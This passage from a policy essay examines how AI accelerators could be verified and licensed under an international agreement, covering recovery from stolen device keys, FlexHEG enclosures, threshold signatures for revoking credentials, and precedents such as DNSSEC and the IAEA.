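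At the same pace, a million accelerators would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years. Petrie and Aarne, using Epoch AI's figures, say an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development between 2.7 and 3.9 years after its successor is launched. Many of the chips would therefore be obsolete before an inspector reached them. A regime of that size needs either several thousand re-enrolments a day or chips that can recover without a visit.

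### Designs that limit the damage

One way to avoid visits is to give each chip spare keys. The factory would put several independent secrets in the fuses and record the public key for each, but the chip would use only one at a time. If that key leaked, the maker would release signed firmware that permanently switched the chip to the next secret. The regulator would already have the right public key, which solves the bootstrapping problem. At 256 bits each, eight secrets need 2,048 fuse bits, which take up very little space.

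A spare key is safe from side-channel attacks until the chip starts using it, but an ion beam or a boot ROM flaw could expose all the keys at once. An owner who had extracted one key with a voltage fault could wait for the chip to switch to a spare and extract that too. Spare keys are therefore most useful against someone who no longer has the chip, such as a courier or a previous owner.

If the chip generates its own keys, the maker has no private keys to lose. The Estonian cards showed that somebody must still check that the chip generated them. A key generated on the chip is also as easy to extract as a fused one.

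The main version of Petrie's off-switch uses no device secrets. Each of the thousands of blocks on the chip generates a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds to a usage allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops some simple but essential function, such as routing data. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

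Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of an H100. The design works only in new chips and needs their designers' cooperation. Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Each request also sends about ten kilobytes out of the chip, which might worry the operator of an isolated data centre.

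The blocks do not identify the chip, so they cannot replace device keys for counting chips. They could still limit what a cheat gains from stolen keys. If the authority issues licences for only as much computing as the declared chips can do, hidden chips have to share that allowance or stay off. However, the owner can forward licences to a secret site, so the scheme limits the total amount of computing but does not show where it happens.

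The secret worth stealing is now the authority's signing key, since a thief who had it could license any number of chips for as long as they lasted. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys may be awkward, because the public key is part of the circuitry and a new key would presumably require a change to the factory's masks. Petrie also wants backups of the signing key in several places, because every chip would stop permanently if it were lost.

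The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, keeps the device key but is meant to destroy it before a thief can reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs its reports. It could also permanently disable the accelerator.

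Banks and governments already use small security processors in enclosures of this kind. Petrie and Aarne count four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American certification scheme. They know of no public break of any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. They still think states can likely defeat the best enclosures available today, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate. An accelerator is harder to enclose than a small security processor because coolant has to flow in and out of the enclosure to remove its heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a chip like Nvidia's B200.

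False alarms would bring back the bootstrapping problem, because a device that erases its key by mistake cannot prove its identity remotely and an inspector has to visit. If one device in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a fleet of 100,000 would need 100 extra visits a year, which is manageable. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but a technician would have to break the seal whenever a part inside failed.

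Expiring licences deal with owners who refuse to update. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that name a minimum firmware version. The chip stops if its firmware is older than that or if it has run too long without a new licence. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore an urgent fix for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators, especially at sites with no outside connection. If the chip measures time by counting its own cycles, an owner could also save the remaining allowance by leaving the chip idle.

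Licences and FlexHEG might both work on accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne think operators could fit separately made FlexHEG parts to existing accelerators, but expect firmware changes to be quicker. Modified firmware could require regular authorisation, but the maker would have to write and sign the firmware, and the owner would have to install it. A voltage fault might also let the owner load different firmware.

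| Design | Size or cost | Readiness | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare key slots | 256 fuse bits per slot | New chips only | The need for visits after a theft by someone who no longer has the chip |
| Off-switch blocks | About 0.5% of the chip for 10,000 blocks | New chips only | Unlicensed computing, even with stolen device keys |
| FlexHEG | $10 million to $100 million to develop; price per device unknown | 1 to 3 years for a basic tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres; 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in versions to displace older chips | Key theft by opening the device |
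| Expiring licences | Mostly firmware and administration | Possible on existing chips with the maker's help | Time spent on vulnerable firmware |

The dates in the table are Petrie and Aarne's estimates. For the longest, they add together the one to four years makers need to change their designs and the time older chips take to become obsolete. In April 2025, they wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that now looks unlikely for anything built into the chip.

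### When the signature algorithm fails

Each of these recoveries assumes that nobody can compute a private key from the matching public key. If a mathematical advance made this computation practical for the algorithm in the chips, it would expose every device key at once, along with the signing root and perhaps the key that authorises firmware. The attacker would need only the public keys, as with the ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips, but a failure of the algorithm would affect every maker that used it.

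This possibility became much less remote in the first week of December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three American security offices announced on 2 December that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but that the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses, which are mathematical, while testing unreleased models. In the statement, the companies name no algorithms and withhold the methods, but say that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

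Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries affect accelerators. Nvidia says the H100's identity key is an elliptic-curve key, and Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, as Intel does for SGX reports. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common form of ECDSA. This might point to a current break, but some former officials told Johnson that such moves were more about future uncertainty.

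There also seems to be no public list of the signature schemes that accelerators' boot ROMs use to check firmware. A regulator should ask the makers for one, because nobody can change the boot ROM later. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns operators of sensitive American networks that hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and tells them to plan for replacing equipment where necessary. Design & Reuse reprinted the NSA's notice as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*.

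Whether an accelerator can get a post-quantum identity key depends on what is in its fuses. Suppose they hold a random seed *S*, and the chip computes its elliptic-curve key as *d* = *H*(*S*), where *H* is a one-way function. Someone who breaks the elliptic-curve algorithm learns *d* but not *S*. New firmware can then derive a post-quantum key from *S*, and a maker that kept a copy of *S* can certify that key.

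If the fuses hold *d* itself, as Nvidia's description of the H100 suggests, the attacker can compute anything the chip derives from it. The chip would need another secret, or have to generate a random key and store it somewhere safe.

If the maker has no copy of a chip's secrets, the chip has to authenticate its new key by signing it with the old one. That signature is good evidence only while nobody else can compute the old private key. Once someone can, the chip again has no trusted key with which to authenticate a new one, and neither does any other chip of its kind. A regulator should therefore have chips register post-quantum keys early, even if the old algorithm may stay secure for years.

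A new identity key does not help much if the boot ROM still relies on the broken algorithm, because an attacker could forge the maker's signature on altered firmware, load it into a chip and copy the new key. In the mailing-list discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) calls this kind of problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", since the maker chooses at manufacture which root the device trusts and may be unable to change it.

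Hardware with a post-quantum boot ROM has only begun to appear. *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Altera now sells the first general-purpose family of reprogrammable chips whose root of trust uses ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum signature standards. These chips are not AI accelerators. MITRE, an American research organisation, found that products with post-quantum key exchange are shipping while post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to Ivezic's summary in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026). This lag affects attestation, which depends on signatures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design some of their own AI chips, endorsed a faster move to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Nvidia, AMD and Intel did not sign it, though this is not evidence that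 they have no plans to move.

The new algorithms could fail too. Johnson reports that NIST, the American standards agency, stands by them. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. A boot ROM could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both.

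Petrie applies the same idea to the off-switch by mixing several kinds of block. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay per attempt, that would take about a year. However, this kind of block stores a secret on the chip, which an owner could try to extract.

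If the signature algorithm failed before chips had registered new keys, a valid signature would no longer be evidence that a chip existed. The regulator would have to rely on random inspections, seals and factory records, and each chip would need a visit before it could attest again. Visiting a million accelerators at 500 a day would take eight years, as in the programme described above.

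## Who may revoke a chip's credentials under an international agreement

At present only Nvidia can revoke an H100's certificate. It holds the signing root and runs the service that verifiers use to check whether the certificate is still valid. Intel and AMD have the same power over the certificates of their own processors. A regulator can keep its own list of chips to refuse, but no other verifier has to follow it. All three companies are American, so they must obey American export rules, sanctions and court orders. A foreign government that buys their chips has no say in what they revoke.

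Foreign owners could reasonably see the power to revoke their chips' certificates as a means of coercion. Suppose a country with 50,000 accelerators gets into a trade dispute with the United States. If Washington ordered the maker to revoke their certificates, every check on those chips could start failing within about a day. Washington might never do this, but the other country would have to negotiate with the possibility in mind. Some American proposals would increase this leverage. CNAS describes operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and suggests using them against owners who acquired chips illegally or refuse a required check. Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable if one party controls it.

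The maker also has commercial reasons to revoke too little or too late. By revoking a key, it admits to customers that the product has failed, and owners whose chips cannot take a new key will want replacements. In 2025 Intel blocked the forgery bot's key within twelve days, but researchers had misused that single key in public. When the shared key of the Gemini Lake family leaked, Intel updated an advisory and announced no revocation.

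### Three powers in one decision

An agreement could give somebody the power to declare a key untrusted, to remove a chip from the lawful count, or to stop a chip from computing. Drafters could easily combine these powers by accident. For example, a treaty might require every lawful chip to have a valid certificate, and the chips might stop working without a licence that only lawful chips can get. One new entry in a revocation list would then make the key untrusted, make the chip unlawful and stop it from computing.

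The harm from a mistake depends on how much the decision covers. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which someone wrongly acts against 10,000 chips and corrects the error three days later.

| Decision | Immediate effect | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the keys untrusted | The chips keep running, but verifiers reject their reports | Customers who need attestation take their work elsewhere |
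| Remove the chips from the count | The chips keep running outside the register | The owner looks like a smuggler, or the country buys 10,000 replacements and keeps the originals |
| Stop the chips | All work on them ends | 720,000 chip-hours, and an outage for every service that depended on them |

The temptation to abuse the power to revoke credentials grows with the consequences of revocation. A government gains little by making a rival's attestation reports fail, more by making the rival appear to have violated the agreement, and could gain a great deal by shutting down the rival's data centres during a crisis.

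Automatic rules could also let a rival disable an honest owner's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips which depend on licences could be disabled if they are not where their owner registered them. A rival could use copied keys to frame an honest owner and trigger such a rule, so an inspector should inspect the chips before anyone disables them.

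The best argument for having the power to disable chips is that it could be used on chips that have gone missing. Suppose a government says that 2,000 accelerators were lost at sea, and other governments suspect that they are in a secret data centre. If the chips need licences to run, all the governments can agree to withhold the licences, which makes the chips useless wherever they are. The FlexHEG report suggests this as a way to restore confidence after a genuine loss. Withholding licences in this case carries little risk of abuse, because the owner has already said that the chips are gone.

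### Five possible holders

The maker and the exporting state could both revoke a chip's credentials quickly, but the host state, where the chips are, has reason to distrust them. Other parties have as much reason to distrust the host state, since it may be cheating.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Often learns of flaws first and already has the necessary systems | Delays to protect sales, or acts on its government's orders |
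| Exporting state | Can compel the maker | Uses revocation as a sanction |
| Host state | Can inspect and penalise owners under its own law | Protects its own secret programme |
| Treaty body | Can apply one procedure to every party | Acts slowly, and becomes a target for anyone who wants its key |
| Group that must sign jointly | No member can act alone | Members deadlock, or some collude against another |

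The FlexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues leaves open who would have the power to set a chip's rules. It could be the chip's owner, a quorum of states, or something in between.

Different parties can hold different powers over a chip's credentials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a system in which the host state controls licences in full view of inspectors. A small, known set of the state's own chips issues licences to all its others, and inspectors monitor every message to and from that set. Inspectors can therefore see which chips have licences, but they cannot veto a licence. Sabotage of the issuing chips could leave all the country's other chips without licences, so the report recommends keeping backups in highly secure places.

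Decisions about keys suit a joint group better. The group could create its own signing root and use it to certify the public keys on each maker's factory list. A maker could not then remove a chip from a register that relied on the group's certificates just by revoking the maker's own certificate. The group could also revoke a key when the maker preferred not to. None of this requires a change to the chip.

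The maker would still control the firmware, and could be ordered to sign an update that disables chips or exposes their keys. According to the RAND report, it may be feasible to transfer firmware approval to a chosen verifier by revoking the maker's key. On chips already in use, this would depend on whether the boot ROM can accept a different key.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose any three of the group's five members can revoke a key. The simplest way to enforce this is to count signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this in their account of firmware updates. The device stores the public keys of all authorised signers and accepts an update once it has *k* valid signatures from different signers. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required.

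Threshold signing achieves the same thing with one key and one signature. Let *d* be the group's private key. To share it, choose random numbers *a* and *b* and form the curve

*f*(*x*) = *d* + *ax* + *bx*²,

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number. Member 1 gets *f*(1), member 2 gets *f*(2), and so on. Three points are enough to determine the curve and therefore *d*, which is *f*(0). Two points are consistent with every possible value of *d*, so two members who collude learn nothing about it.

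For example, let the modulus be 23, *d* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The five shares are 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3. Members 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with the formula 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), which gives 36 − 63 + 11 = −16, or 7 modulo 23. Any other three members can do the same with different multipliers.

In practice the members should never recover *d*, because whoever saw it could sign alone. Schnorr signatures make this easy to avoid. The signer computes *s* = *k* + *e* × *d*, where *k* is a fresh secret random number and *e* is a hash that includes the message. Each of the three signing members can multiply their share by the right multiplier and by *e*, add their part of *k*, and send the result. The three results add up to *s*. ECDSA requires a more complicated exchange because it divides by *k*. The five members can also create the key jointly, by each making a random curve and adding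 the curves together, so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

Separate signatures show which members approved a decision and work with any algorithm, including post-quantum ones. A threshold signature is shorter, and the members can change without every verifier loading a new list of public keys.

With either method, a group of *n* members that requires *k* signatures can act whenever any *k* of them agree, and any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a decision by refusing to sign.

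| Signatures required from five members | Members needed to force a wrongful revocation | Members needed to block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Major states would probably insist on a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers giving states different numbers of votes and argues that any major state without enough votes to block new rules would fear collusion by the others. (It says blocking takes *n* − *k* votes, where *n* is the total and *k* is the number needed to pass a rule, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes leaves its opponents the three they need.) The paper therefore focuses on a small set of approvers who must all sign every change. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. The drawback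 is that the rules could be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver would accept.

Licences reverse the effect of the threshold. A chip stops when its licence isn't renewed, so requiring more signatures for renewal makes chips easier to shut down. If renewal takes five signatures out of five, one member can shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. If it takes three, any three members can do so. The FlexHEG report proposes accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

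The report treats firmware that expires similarly. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, it would let some fraction of them, such as a majority, extend the life of the current one. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. One way to address secret extensions is to keep each approver's key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs. Revocation lists should have serial numbers too, because a dishonest signer could otherwise give different lists to different verifiers.

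### Precedents from other systems

The internet's domain name system translates names into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, signs the answers. The chain of signatures leads up to one root key. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the hardware module that contains the key, so blocking the key's use would take refusals from five officers. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, or with PTI and Verisign, which help run it. The module contains the whole key, so this is not threshold signing. New keys must come from ceremonies planned in advance.

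Replacing the root key is slow. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key first appeared on 11 January 2025 and was due to begin signing on 11 October 2026. DNS-OARC's *Root KSK Rollover 2026* lists the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027, two years after the new key appeared. ICANN explains that the servers that look up names must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. The wait makes it harder for someone who has stolen the old key to introduce a false successor, because the real operators have time to notice. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the servers that report their status had adopted the new key. A treaty group could use this method for routine changes to its own root key but would need a much faster procedure for a stolen chip key.

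Browser makers have shown that revocation can be fast without a treaty or a vote. In 2011, after intruders used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates, including one for Google, the main browser makers stopped trusting the company within days. It went bankrupt the same month. In 2024 Google used a milder method against another authority, Entrust. From that autumn, Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates but accepted existing ones until they expired, which gave websites time to switch authorities. If a chip maker's signing root were stolen, a regulator could also set a cut-off date, but it would need a public log of when each certificate appeared, because the thief could backdate false ones.

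A handful of companies make these decisions for most of the world's internet users. People accept this partly because they can switch browsers, whereas a country under a chip treaty would have to accept the treaty's verifier.

The passport system is closer to what rival governments might accept. Each country has its own signing root, which certifies the keys that sign the data in its passport chips. Governments exchange root certificates and revocation lists, many of them through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each country revokes its own keys and decides which passports to accept at its border, so ICAO does not decide whose passports are valid. A passport with a faulty chip remains valid, and an officer can inspect it by hand. An accelerator with a revoked key should be treated similarly, since an inspector can still count it. But the passport system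 relies on the fact that a country normally wants others to trust its documents. A country with its own signing root for AI chips could certify chips that do not exist.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates collecting evidence from judging compliance. When a seal breaks, which sometimes happens by accident, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements of the nuclear material behind it, so they ask for an explanation and may measure the material again. A finding of non-compliance goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which reports it to the United Nations Security Council. As Ansari points out, the agency works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear facility remotely. Officials who could stop data centres under a chip treaty would therefore have more power than nuclear inspectors have.

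### Rules for suspending and revoking a key

Proposals for AI agreements cover the approval of firmware and training runs in more detail than the revocation of a single chip's key. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their policies for keeping declared facilities compliant into five groups, none specifically about control of keys. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip verification. The multiparty control in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require every party to approve a large training run before it starts. Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what to do if a signatory does not respond.

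An agreement would have to specify how much evidence each decision requires. Answers from two distant places under the same identity, or a credible report of a new flaw, should be enough to suspend a key, since the chip can keep running during the suspension. Permanent revocation should require proof that somebody copied the key or could have copied it using a demonstrated flaw. Removing a chip from the count should require certified destruction, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence. If inspectors cannot find a chip, the register should list it as missing, because it may be running somewhere else.

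With five members, two signatures could be enough for an emergency suspension and three for a permanent revocation. The suspension would end after, say, 14 days unless a third member agreed to extend it, and the same two members could not start another on the same evidence. This would stop a small group from keeping a rival's chips suspended indefinitely. But a stolen key might become acceptable again if the members deadlocked. Cautious customers could still refuse it, as they can with their own lists today.

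A member should not vote on chips in its own territory, because a state that had secretly copied its chips' keys would have a strong reason to block their revocation. With that member excluded, three of the other four would have to agree, so two allies of the accused state could still block a decision.

The owner and the host state should get notice of a suspension only when it takes effect, because an earlier warning would give a thief time to use the key. The notice should include the evidence and the date the suspension expires. If the group suspects that chips are missing, inspectors should arrive with the notice, before the owner can bring the chips back.

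Appeals about a single chip could be quick, since an inspector can examine it. An owner who produced the chip with its seal intact could re-enrol it and resume normal use. Disputes over a whole chip model would need a technical panel with no members from the maker's home state or the state that made the complaint. The panel should have a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a long appeal could itself become a punishment.

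The agreement must also not punish honest owners for reporting a stolen key, because an owner who would have to replace the accelerator may not report the theft. The register should therefore keep the chip listed as "declared but unverified", and re-enrolment should be free for owners who report promptly. The maker should pay when its own design flaw caused the problem. This gives the maker one more reason to deny the flaw, which is another argument for letting the joint group revoke credentials without the maker's consent.

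*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to ambiguous evidence of a violation, in roughly increasing order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the site, a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and partial penalties. It leaves open how to tell whether a government was behind a company's violation, but suggests requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their own hardware or territory, so that a failure to report becomes evidence of complicity. This could work for stolen keys too, but only where the company or government had a realistic chance of noticing the theft.

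### Telling a rival about a flaw

A maker that finds a way to extract keys has to explain enough for other parties to protect the chip count. But a dishonest owner who learns the method can copy the keys before installing the fix. If the maker explains nothing, the other parties have to trust that the flaw exists, and they may suspect that the maker's government invented it to disrupt their data centres. Secrecy would also let that government use the flaw first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes the broader problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state believes that proving its compliance will make it less secure.

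This week's announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI makes the problem more pressing because the companies withheld their methods. If a foreign government were asked to retire its accelerators because of a similar announcement, it could not check whether the request was justified.

Disclosing the flaw in stages would help. On the first day, the maker would tell every party which models were affected and give each of them a hash of the full technical report. The hash would let them detect any later change to the report without revealing the attack method. A small laboratory with staff from several parties would then receive the report and try to reproduce the attack on its own chip. If it succeeded, the laboratory would set a deadline for the fix, and all parties would receive the technical details after the deadline.

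The laboratory's staff could still leak the method to their governments. A short deadline limits the damage if a firmware update can fix the flaw. If the fix requires new hardware, the method will remain useful for years, and the group should assume that every state capable of using it will eventually learn it.

### When a party leaves

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors in December 2002, before announcing its withdrawal the following month. The parties to a chip agreement should expect something similar and decide in advance what happens to a departing state's share of the signing key, to its chips and to the register.

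When a state leaves the agreement, the remaining members can replace their shares of the private key with new shares of the same key, which will not work with the departing state's old share. They must also delete their old shares, because in a three-of-five scheme the departing state would need only two of them to sign. If each member instead signs with its own key, verifiers must remove the departing state from their lists of signers.

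The chips are a harder problem, because if they stop without a licence from the group, a country that leaves could lose most of its AI computing within a few months. That risk would discourage countries from leaving, but also from joining, and those that did join might secretly keep chips that need no licence. In Petrie and Aarne's design, chips could fall back to a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke. They acknowledge that choosing these rules is difficult, and that nobody could repair a security flaw in them without the users' cooperation.

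An agreement that only verifies chips is easier to leave than one in which the chips enforce the rules, but it may be more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that when one side abandons a verification-only agreement, the other can immediately do the same, so the first to leave gains only a small lead. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them could get much further ahead while the others work out how to free their own chips. Together with the danger of coercion, this risk is a good reason for a first agreement to leave out the power to stop chips, except those their owners have declared lost.

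When a state withdraws from the agreement, its chips' certificates should remain valid for commercial use. Hospitals and other customers there still need to check machines, and revoking genuine keys as a punishment would weaken trust in revocation. The register should mark the chips as outside the agreement from the day the withdrawal takes effect.

Before then, the remaining parties will want a final count of the departing state's chips. Three months contain about 65 working days, so inspectors who can process 500 chips a day could check only 32,500 of a country's 100,000. They could check a random sample instead, if the departing state still let them in.
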